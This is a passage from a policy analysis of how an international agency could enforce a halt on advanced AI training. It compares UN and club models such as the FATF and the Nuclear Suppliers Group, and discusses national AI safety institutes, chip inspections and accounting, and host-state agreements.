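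Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, argues that the United States needs an act of Congress to leave the WHO because it joined through one (Fortune, 2026). Trump withdrew without an act of Congress. A president could probably leave a halt agency the same way unless Congress had forbidden it beforehand.

Congress has limited the president's power to withdraw from one organization, NATO. A law passed in December 2023 forbids the president to leave without either the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law, but the law approving a halt treaty should include a similar clause. Even if a court later struck the clause down, the lawsuit might delay an exit. The clause would not stop a president from formally keeping the United States in the agency while withholding dues and turning inspectors away.

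Rejoining a treaty might be easier than joining it the first time. Galbraith argues that a president could rejoin the UN climate convention, one of the 66 bodies on the withdrawal list, using the Senate's original consent from 1992. Nobody has tried this. If it worked for a halt treaty, a new president could rejoin without winning 67 Senate votes again.

### Whether the UN is the real objection

Other evidence besides the memorandum suggests that a UN agency would be unworkable for Washington. In March 2026 the American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said that the United States would stop taking part in UN agencies that "undermine our sovereignty and cannot be reformed". In July the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that provided no money for the UN's regular budget and banned funding for the WHO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department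 of State, and Related Programs* (2026). A halt agency inside the UN would face this hostility from the start.

One counterargument is that Washington objects to binding international control wherever it is housed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* accuses many of the 66 bodies of promoting "global governance", without separating UN bodies from others. Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reported that Kratsios warned the Security Council against letting international dialogue "in this forum and in others" drift towards global governance. An administration that took this view would probably not accept the same inspectors just because they worked for a group of states outside the UN.

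This reply is persuasive about the present administration but too sweeping about the United States in general. The country remains in the UN, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that countries are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement than to leave other organizations. This finding may understate how often tough enforcement drives countries away, since governments that dislike strict rules tend not to join. But it suggests that a government that had knowingly accepted inspections would not necessarily leave because of them.

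American voters are less hostile to the UN than their government is. The political scientist Brian Greenhill cited a 2025 Pew survey in which 57 percent approved of the UN and 41 percent disapproved (Clary, 2026, *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations*). His own research suggests that Americans are more likely to support a policy if the UN has endorsed it.

A tie to the UN would probably matter most in the Senate. A president who wanted a halt would already have accepted binding limits, but the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty would almost certainly have to include many Republicans, and some of them might support inspections but not under the UN. An autonomous treaty organization with a modest UN relationship agreement would be easier to defend to them than a UN specialized agency, and it could still report violations to the Security Council. Removing every link to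 the UN might win a few more votes, but the agency would lose support in countries that trust the UN more than they trust the United States.

### Terms for leaving a halt agency

Most international organizations require six months to a year of notice. The recent draft halt treaties require twelve months, which would give the other members time to negotiate, but the president who gave notice would often still be in office when the period ended. With a one-year period, a president could complete an exit within a four-year term by giving notice in the first three years. With a two-year period, as at the ILO, the president would have to give notice in the first two years. A four-year period would always leave the final decision to the winner of the next election.

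If the notice period were very long, a government that believed it had to leave quickly might ignore the treaty altogether, and inspectors would lose access at once. Two years seems a reasonable compromise, provided that all limits and inspections continue until the last day. The treaty should require this explicitly, because the United States stopped funding the WHO and recalled its staff long before its notice expired.

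Financial obligations would do little to stop a superpower from leaving. The WHO has been unable to collect $260.6 million from the United States, a trivial sum compared with what American companies spend on AI. A halt agency could at least require each member to deposit two years' dues when it joined. The deposit would pay for inspections during the notice period even if the member stopped contributing.

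Hardware gives the remaining members better leverage. They could stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines as soon as a country gave notice of withdrawal, rather than waiting for it to leave. But the United States would still have its existing chips and might refuse to surrender them. The treaty should therefore require members to reduce those stocks early, while relations are good, by dismantling clusters they don't need for permitted work. A president who later decided to leave would first have to rebuild those clusters, which could take years if Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to sell.

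The treaty should also let a member cancel its withdrawal notice at any time before it takes effect, without reapplying. Biden was able to keep the United States in the WHO in 2021 because the first notice had not yet taken effect. A new president who wanted to stay in a halt agency should not need China's permission.

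## Clubs of states: the FATF and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

A halt agency outside the UN might be easier to get through the US Senate, but a small group of states would have to impose the halt on everyone else. Two existing clubs do something similar. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets nearly every country to police money laundering, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides which countries its members may sell nuclear equipment to. Neither has a treaty, and most of the countries that follow their rules had no vote on them.

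### How the FATF puts pressure on outsiders

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the FATF in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other members, including Australia and Switzerland. It has since grown to about 40 members, including China. Under its standards, governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The standards have no legal force of their own, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies.

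Experts from other countries review each government's laws and whether they work in practice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes these reviews as only "somewhat more intrusive" than letting governments report on themselves. They are also slow, and the current round, which began in late 2025, will take nearly six years.

The FATF puts a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" if the government agrees to fix them, and on its "black list" if the government does not cooperate. The FATF asks other governments to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries. Grey-listing carries no formal restrictions, but banks run extra checks on customers from listed countries, and some drop those customers because the checks cost money.

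Economists disagree about how much this costs the country. Several early studies found little effect. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. In a country that produces $100 billion a year, quarterly inflows would fall by $325 million to $650 million on the newer estimate and by about $1.9 billion on the older one. The newer estimate is probably lower in part because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to exclude what banks did before the announcement, when they could already expect a bad review. Even the lower estimate would worry a finance minister. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent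 of what they had lost.

The pressure worked on Pakistan, which passed a series of laws after the FATF grey-listed it in 2018 and came off the list in 2022. But the lists have little effect on countries with less to lose. In February 2021 the black list consisted of Iran and North Korea, which sanctions had already shut out of most international banking. Powerful countries also tend to avoid being listed. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but it stayed off both lists.

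### How a club got the Security Council's support

In July 2005 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1617, which "strongly urges" all UN members to implement the FATF's standards. At a meeting that lasted two minutes (United Nations, 2005), all fifteen members voted in favour, including China, which did not join the FATF until 2007. FATF's *Annual Report 2005-2006* called the resolution a "formal endorsement". In 2019 the Council went further with Resolution 2462, which recognized the FATF's "essential role" in setting global standards, according to the FATF's announcement that day.

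The FATF gained UN support without giving the UN control over its members, budget or lists, so a halt agency founded as a club could still get UN support later. But Resolution 1617 came sixteen years after the FATF was founded and only urges compliance, while a halt club would need a binding resolution as soon as its founders signed.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the next year to agree on rules for nuclear exports. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and France, which had not joined the NPT. Cold War rivals could cooperate because none of them wanted more countries to have the bomb.

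The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export laws. Since 1992 the guidelines have called for members to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, with an exception for the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes. The club therefore relies on an agency with formal ties to the UN to check its members' customers. Export-control groups of this kind also try to stop a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

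The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2008, the United States wanted to sell nuclear technology to India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India had never joined the NPT and did not open its military sites to inspectors, so the group would have to exempt it from the rules. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist. All 45 members at the time agreed to the exemption on 6 September, after heavy American lobbying and a renewed Indian promise not to test.

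India applied to join the group in 2016, but China blocked its admission, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. China has built reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full inspections either. China says it had agreed to the sales before it joined the group in 2004. The United States disputed this, but the group had no way to stop the work.

A chip club could face the same kind of lobbying. A Gulf state with American data centres, for example, might ask for an exemption, and its supporters in Washington might press the smaller members to agree. Consensus gives those members a veto, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand found theirs hard to use against the United States. The club could make exemptions harder to get by requiring inspectors to certify first that the buyer meets every limit, and by publishing each government's vote.

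The club could agree at the start that the limit on training would fall by a fixed proportion each year unless every member agreed to leave it unchanged. This would stop a single member from blocking tighter limits.

### Applying export controls to chips

A supplier club for AI chips could leave most of the electronics trade alone, since Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. It would also have few companies to watch, as he thinks reports from just six, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start a register of these chips.

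The club could also require safeguards in the chips themselves, a kind of control that uranium suppliers don't have over fuel once it has left the country. Belfield describes a chip that would slow down or stop if it did not keep receiving digital permission to run, and another that would start a large training run only if several parties approved. If engineers could make these designs secure, the United States and China could each hold one of the keys needed for approval.

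Belfield's argument that chips are hard to stockpile is much weaker in a halt. He is right that companies in a race have to keep buying chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. If everyone else had stopped, a company with old chips would have no competitors with newer ones to keep up with, and it could make up for slower chips by training for longer. Export controls would limit how fast a violator's stock grew, but inspectors would still have to find the chips it already had.

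The closest thing to a chip club today is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, when the Netherlands joined (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Taiwan endorsed the initiative's principles in a separate statement, which avoided the question of Taiwan's status. Pax Silica plans to test a system in Panama's ports that tracks the origin of goods and speeds up shipments, and similar technology could help an agency track chips. However, the initiative's declaration is non-binding and its purpose is to expand the AI industry, so its members have not agreed to anything like a halt.

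### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would combine both clubs' methods. It would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies, that had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

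The most original part of the proposal is that a country might have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violator because each would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to the certified market, so governments would punish violators by default. Trager and colleagues admit that the rule would be harder to agree on at the start. They also warn that if one very large market left, it could set off a chain of departures, which is a serious weakness given how readily the United States has left other bodies.

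One standard could require a licence to train any model above 10²⁴ operations. The draft halt treaties set their ceiling at the same number, so it would be easy to rewrite the licence requirement as a ban. Changing who does the inspecting would be harder. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to supervise their own companies, partly because foreign inspectors might learn how the most advanced models work. That is reasonable for ordinary safety rules, but in a halt it would require China and the United States to trust each other's officials to report honestly on domestic companies.

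A halt agency could use certification for most countries and send its own inspectors into the United States, China and any other country with a large stock of chips. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the organization would also monitor companies for any government that asked, which would help countries that cannot afford a regulator. The halt agency would also have to cover military AI, which Trager and colleagues leave out because they expect progress there to be slower.

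They doubt that the organization should belong to the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council have conflicting interests in AI and referrals to the Council are, in their view, "highly politicized". They suggest that it could instead be a private non-profit, like the body that manages internet domain names, or a partnership between governments and companies. Neither would be suitable for enforcing a halt, because armed forces would be very unlikely to open their data centres to a private body, and companies should not help run the agency that is stopping them.

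### Altman's forum

OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a club for AI in the *Financial Times* at the start of July 2026. The "US-led international forum" would set standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He compared it to the arrangements for aviation safety, finance and nuclear energy.

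It is unclear whether China would be welcome. In May an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, said the company would support an American-led body that included China, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). But after Altman raised the idea at the G7 summit in June, Lehane described it as a forum for "democratic countries", Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported. At the same summit Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The board would be a better model for a halt than the G7, because the G20 created it and China is a member.

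Enforcement is also unsettled. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that voluntary standards would be mere suggestions and cited the FATF's blacklisting as the kind of penalty AI standards need. The incentive Altman proposed, access to the best models, suits standards well but suits a halt less well, because a halt would stop companies from producing better models. A halt coalition could still offer access to existing models, and to chips for permitted work.

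The main published criticism came from Chesterman and Hall, two former members of the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they pointed out that Altman had left out the UN in the week its Global Dialogue was about to meet in Geneva. They conceded that the UN is slow, but said it gives every country a seat, which no club of powerful states or companies does. They called for an independent International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would gather evidence, support common safety tests and help governments regulate.

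Yet Chesterman and Hall would also start with a coalition. They think waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and countries such as Britain, India, Japan and Singapore should begin without letting the United States and China delay them. This could work for their agency because it would not license models and could do useful research without either superpower. But a halt agency that started without the United States and China would have very little to inspect.

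### The problem of China

A club that excluded China could not halt AI, because it could deny Chinese companies new chips but not take away the ones they have. Belfield judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making everything it needed, but a halt might have to last that long. In the meantime, Chinese companies would keep working on AI while American ones could not, and pressure in Washington to abandon the halt would grow.

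A club that included China would have to treat it as an equal. China did accept rules that others had written when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the FATF, but it joined the first 29 years after it began and the second 18 years after. China is more powerful now and has its own AI organization in Shanghai. It is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centres if they are working for a forum that calls itself American-led.

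Equal treatment would require substantial concessions from the United States. China would need the same rights as the United States over the choice of director, the budget and the limits, and inspectors would have to visit American sites on the same terms. The two governments would also have to deal with American chip controls, because China would be unlikely to help deny chips to other countries while it was the main target. Belfield suggests a solution in his proposed chip agreement, which would loosen the controls on any country that could prove it was meeting the safety standards. Under a halt, China could buy chips for permitted work in facilities that inspectors had already checked. This would be a real risk for the United States, because those chips could still run existing military AI.

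The best answer seems to be a core of two equal powers that other countries join later, as in the MIRI coalition. Trager and colleagues note that even rivals such as the permanent members of the Security Council all want to prevent global catastrophes and to stop smaller groups from using AI to threaten them. They also think starting small may make a wider agreement easier, because countries that hold out for better terms know that the founders can go ahead without them.

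The NPT started in much this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. After other countries objected, the superpowers agreed to changes, including a commitment to pursue disarmament and a limit of 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Almost every country eventually joined.

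Two founders of a halt could win similar support, but they should avoid the flaw in the NPT's disarmament promise, which set no date. The nuclear powers still have their weapons, and other members bitterly resent this. A promise to open the halt agency's council "in time" would invite the same distrust. The founding agreement should instead set a date, perhaps two years after it takes effect, for other countries to elect members to the council. Each founder could keep a veto over loosening the limits, as reassurance that the other could not restart the race. The enlarged council could decide most other matters by majority vote.

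### Countries bound without a vote

A country that can buy chips only from a club's members has little choice in practice but to follow the club's rules. The club can still argue that it binds nobody, because its members are just choosing whom to trade with and other countries are free to ignore the rules. That is roughly correct in law, although trade treaties limit how far governments can discriminate, and China has challenged American chip controls at the World Trade Organization.

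Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that FATF listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance while damaging their economies, and other work linking listing to cuts in aid and lending. In their own results, the fall in inflows after listing is concentrated in emerging and developing economies. The countries hurt most can therefore be those with the least say in the system, and their governments may learn to satisfy reviewers without fixing the problem. If governments treated a chip register the same way, it would be useless for enforcing a halt.

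The stronger defence of a halt club is that superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, so declining to sign the treaty does not give a country the right to build it. People accept similar reasoning about a neighbour who stores explosives. But the argument depends on the danger being as great as the founders believe, and many governments doubt that it is. The founders would also have a conflict of interest in judging the danger, because a halt would preserve their lead in AI.

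The club's members could answer part of this objection by accepting the same limits and inspections as everyone else from the first day, which the nuclear powers did not do under the NPT. They could also give outsiders rights that don't slow the agency down. Before listing a country, the agency would publish its evidence and hear the government's reply, unless it had found an illegal training run in progress. An independent panel, with some members chosen by countries outside the club, could overturn a listing. Once inspectors confirmed that the country had fixed the problem, club members would have to resume chip sales within days. They could do this more reliably than the FATF, which cannot order private banks to return to a country it has delisted.

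Countries without a vote on the training limits could still have one on how to share the benefits of permitted AI, which affects them directly. They could also complain publicly when the General Assembly debates the agency's annual report. Some governments would still reject the arrangement, and the club would have to enforce it against them anyway. The founders should admit this, because telling those governments that they had consented would add to their resentment.

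## National AI safety institutes as parts of a halt agency

A halt agency would need experts on large AI models, whether the UN or a club of countries ran it. Several governments already employ such experts in AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. The institutes could lend the agency staff and laboratories from the start, but no government created its institute to detect secret training of models.

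### The institutes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most money of the national institutes. It is a research organisation within the science ministry, and it tests leading models before companies release them. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. AI companies cooperate voluntarily, and no British law obliges them to hand over a model.

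The American counterpart, part of NIST, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Despite the new name, the centre works on AI in general.

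CAISSI is also struggling. La Nación reports that one director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Other parts of the US government hold the power to stop a model. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, recounts that in mid-2026 the White House used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later gave about a hundred American institutions access.

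The European Commission's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025, has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models on the EU market, evaluate the models itself and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Developers must notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in the draft halt treaties. But EU law exempts military AI, and it generally does not cover models that developers keep off the European market.

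| Government | Body | Can it compel companies? | In the international network |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | No | Yes |
| United States | CAISSI | No | Yes |
| European Union | AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | No | Yes |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | No | Yes |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | No, but a ministry can investigate | Yes |
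| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | No | Yes |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | No | No |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | No, but regulators control public releases | No |

The smaller institutes have limited resources. Canada's, for example, began in 2024 with C$50 million for five years. The Indian and Chinese bodies are networks of existing universities and laboratories.

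### The international network

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Belfield, writing two months earlier, expected it to grow into the International AI Agency he proposed in five steps. The institutes would test the next generation of models, then share data and test models together. Governments would agree on common safeguards at AI summits, check whether companies followed them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. Belfield notes that the British and American institutes had already agreed to test at least one model jointly and to explore exchanging staff.

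The network has since moved away from that path. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose tests, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper records.

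The institutes test models that developers have agreed to hand over. A halt agency would have to establish that certain models do not exist, and a company training one illegally would not submit it for testing. Inspectors would have to look for chips, electricity use and cooling equipment. That work is closer to customs inspection and nuclear material accounting than to anything the institutes do now.

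The institutes' skills would still matter for setting the limits, because somebody must measure how capable the permitted models have become, and the institutes could do this almost immediately. How much they could help with violations depends on how the agency and the institutes divide the work. For example, the agency might receive a tip that 5,000 advanced chips are running in an undeclared warehouse. At half their rated speed, the chips would pass the ceiling in under five days.

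### National authorities that host inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to have a national authority that deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments collect declarations from their chemical companies, pass them to the OPCW and accompany its inspectors. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects the declarations from industry and hosts inspections at chemical plants. The bureau also runs the export controls on AI chips, so it would be a better choice of national authority for a halt than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no power to enter a building.

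If the agency received a tip about chips in a warehouse, it would notify the national authority, which would get the agency's inspectors into the building and order the company to preserve its records. The inspectors would count the chips and report to the agency's council. An AI safety institute could advise the authority, but the treaty would not need one.

The authority's obvious weakness is that it works for the government under suspicion. Under the Convention's rules on challenge inspections, that government gets at least twelve hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. That adds up to five days, enough for the 5,000 chips to finish. The halt drafts' limit of 24 hours is much better. Members must also be willing to request a challenge inspection, and none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

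### Accredited laboratories

The OPCW has its own laboratory but sends inspection samples to national laboratories that it has accredited. Each laboratory must regularly identify chemicals in test samples whose contents it does not know, and can lose its accreditation if it does badly. At least two laboratories analyse every sample sent off site. The OPCW adds control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, and does not tell the laboratories which is which.

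Under a similar system, inspectors at the warehouse would copy the training records, the power logs and perhaps part of the model. Institutes in at least two countries would then independently estimate how much computation the run had used and what the model could do. The institutes would need common methods, and the network's guidance on comparable results is a start. They could also follow the Canadian institute's advice, summarized by the AI Security Institute, to explain their methods openly while withholding dangerous details.

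After the 2013 attack at Ghouta, UN inspectors had to analyse samples to confirm that sarin had been used, and they published their report about two and a half weeks after taking the last ones. A halt agency would not have to wait for laboratory results before acting, because an undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips would break the treaty whatever it was computing. The agency could order the chips switched off on the first day and use the laboratories to find out how far the training had gone and whether copies of the model existed elsewhere.

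Sending evidence to outside laboratories would be riskier than it is in chemistry, because a laboratory could run any model whose weights it received. The agency could more safely bring the institutes' analysts to a secure room on its own premises, with computers that have no outside connection.

### National accounts that the agency checks

Nuclear safeguards start with the state's own bookkeeping. A country with an NPT safeguards agreement must keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check those accounts with measurements of their own. For each part of a plant, they compare what should be there with what is:

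missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

In a nuclear plant that handles liquids and powders, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise. Chips, by contrast, have serial numbers, so every chip that hasn't broken or left the site should be there. The IAEA takes its own measurements because a government can falsify its records. In 1992, the agency's analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, which led to a dispute over its waste sites.

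Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company declared 100,000 chips but had moved 5,000 of them to a secret warehouse, an inspector who looked for *n* randomly chosen serial numbers would have a probability of about 1 − 0.95ⁿ of finding at least one missing. Sixty checks would give a 95 percent chance of catching the company. If only 16 chips were missing, the same confidence would take about 17,000 checks. The difficulty of detecting so few is acceptable because 16 chips, even at their full rated speed, would need about two years to reach the ceiling. Inspectors would also have to visit several sites at once, as the IAEA sometimes does, so that a company could not move the same chips between sites ahead of them.

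Accounts can show where chips are but not what they are doing. As a partial remedy, Belfield describes an auditor sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

In the warehouse case, the agency's inspectors would read the chips' serial numbers on site, and the national accounting office would search for them in its register. A match would identify the company the chips came from. But if smugglers had brought the chips in from abroad, or somebody had bought them before the register existed, the country's accounts would show nothing missing. The accounts therefore also need the manufacturers' sales records. Customs officers and auditors could do most of this work, so the AI safety institutes would have little part in it.

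### One secretariat

Governments could also move the institutes' experts into the agency. The European Central Bank did something similar when it took over the supervision of about 120 of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, partly because national supervisors had been too lenient with their own countries' banks. It recruited about a thousand people, many of them from those supervisors. National authorities still contribute staff to joint teams, but a team's leader usually comes from a different country than the bank it supervises.

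With a staff of this kind, the agency would handle the warehouse case itself, from the tip to the finding, and the national government would only have to let inspectors in. No national institute could delay the analysis or soften its conclusions. The agency's lawyers, auditors and AI specialists would also work together from the start, which no arrangement with separate national bodies can match.

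The euro area could do this because its members had already accepted common laws and a common court. The United States and China share neither. Britain would also be reluctant to give up an institute it has just promised another £120 million. A more realistic plan is to hire some of the institutes' staff and leave the institutes in place. They would have fewer new models to test during a halt, so they could probably spare people.

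The agency should employ experts from national AI safety institutes directly instead of borrowing them. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s relied largely on experts on loan from governments, which paid their salaries. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq, and the reports badly damaged the commission's reputation. Its successor used inspectors who were UN employees. Borrowing staff briefly for training would be less dangerous, provided they did not handle secret evidence.

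### Institutes that answer to their governments

An institute that belongs to a government may protect that government's companies. This is almost explicit in CAISI's mandate, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. A halt would be an extremely burdensome form of regulation. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the centre had begun reporting informally to the White House. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and attention, but China would find it hard to believe a finding that cleared an American company. The White House has also not published the voluntary framework for testing models that it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

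Britain's institute is better funded but no more independent in law. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This is normal for a body meant to advise ministers, but a halt agency could not let the institute judge a British case alone.

Mixed teams are the simplest safeguard. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil, so neither country has to take the other's word. A halt agency could bar people from inspecting their own country and put at least three nationalities on each team. The United States and China would each worry about the other's engineers learning secrets in its data centres. That risk is manageable when inspectors are counting chips, because they don't need to see any software. Both countries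 might prefer analysts from third countries, such as Singapore or Switzerland, when a model has to be examined.

To check the analysts, the agency would use blind duplicate testing, giving two or more institutes the same records, mixed with records from a known legal run and a simulated illegal one. An institute that cleared the simulated run would be either incompetent or biased. AI evaluators already use a related precaution. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that the American company Scale AI developed with CAISSI and keeps private so that models cannot learn the answers beforehand.

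However, it could be difficult to hide a model's origin from an expert. An analyst who had worked with a company's models might recognize a new one from a few pages of output, and the size and layout of a cluster could identify its owner. Blind testing would therefore work best on power logs and counts of operations, with the names removed.

Control samples can also give a hostile government something to exploit. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Russia's foreign minister announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW had to explain that the substance, a precursor of BZ, came from a control sample it had prepared. This convinced most members, but the claim had already spread. A halt agency could give several governments a sealed list of its control samples beforehand and open it as soon as the results were in.

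### Changes of name and purpose

The new names are weaker evidence that governments have lost interest in the worst risks than some critics think, at least in Britain. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, he said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The institute has received large sums since then. An agency that has to find hidden data centres could use people who are used to handling classified information and working with intelligence services.

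The American changes are more worrying for a halt. The National (2026) reported that NIST's AI Safety Consortium has also dropped "safety" from its name and now concentrates on AI innovation and adoption. Staff whose job is to spread a technology are not well placed to police a ban on it. If the US government agreed to a halt, it would have to rewrite CAISI's mandate or, more simply, give enforcement to the bureau that already controls chip exports.

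### States without an institute

Most countries have no AI safety institute, but a country with few AI chips would need only a handful of officials to record imports, keep the register and receive inspectors. Nearly every country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a state with almost no chemical industry can meet its duties under it with a small office. Laboratories are more expensive, but a dozen good ones could serve every member.

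Trust is a harder problem, because countries without their own experts would have to rely on laboratories in countries with large AI industries, and the current network of institutes includes neither China nor India. The agency could pay for laboratories in, for example, Brazil, Kenya and India, and assign one of them to every serious case. Until those laboratories passed the same blind tests as the others, their analysts could work alongside established teams but would not sign the findings.

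### The institutes under each placement

A UN specialized agency could use the institutes as the WHO uses its collaborating centres. These are more than 800 national institutions that do research and laboratory work for the WHO while remaining under their own governments. Members would probably press for laboratories in every region, and this spread would help poorer countries trust the findings. Members might also press the agency to accredit weak laboratories, so the treaty should set the accreditation standard.

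The UN could house a smaller version without a treaty. Accascina proposes building a small evaluation unit from existing UN assets, such as the International Computing Centre. AI companies would be invited to extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes to this unit. He thinks they would accept because a UN certificate would reassure customers and governments around the world. That is plausible for a company with a model to sell, but a certificate would not help a company that is training a forbidden model.

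In an autonomous treaty organization, the founders could write the whole division of labour into the treaty, as the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The best version would combine several of the precedents. Each state would have a national authority with legal power to open buildings, the agency's employees would count the chips, and accredited institutes would analyse whatever the inspectors found. The institutes would remain national bodies, but none would handle a case involving its own country.

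A club of American allies could use the present network almost as it stands, but it could not verify a halt without China. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would rely mainly on their own intelligence services to check each other. CAISSI and the Chinese association would probably become technical advisers to those services. Britain would have the best-equipped institute but no vote on the council, and the Coalition Technical Body might hire the institute's staff.

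## Headquarters, host states and immunities

The government of the country that hosts a halt agency's headquarters will control the local airport, power supply and police. A host-state agreement, the treaty between the organization and that country, limits how the government can use this control. But the agreement binds only the host, and much of what could stop the agency's inspectors would happen in other countries.

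### What a host-state agreement settles

The IAEA's agreement with Austria, reprinted in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (IAEA, 1959), took effect on 1 March 1958. Austrian officials may not enter the headquarters on official business without the Director General's consent, even to serve a court summons. Austrian law generally applies inside, but the IAEA can make its own rules for the premises. If one of these rules conflicts with Austrian law, the IAEA's rule prevails until the IAEA and Austria settle the dispute. In return, the IAEA must not let people hide there to avoid arrest.

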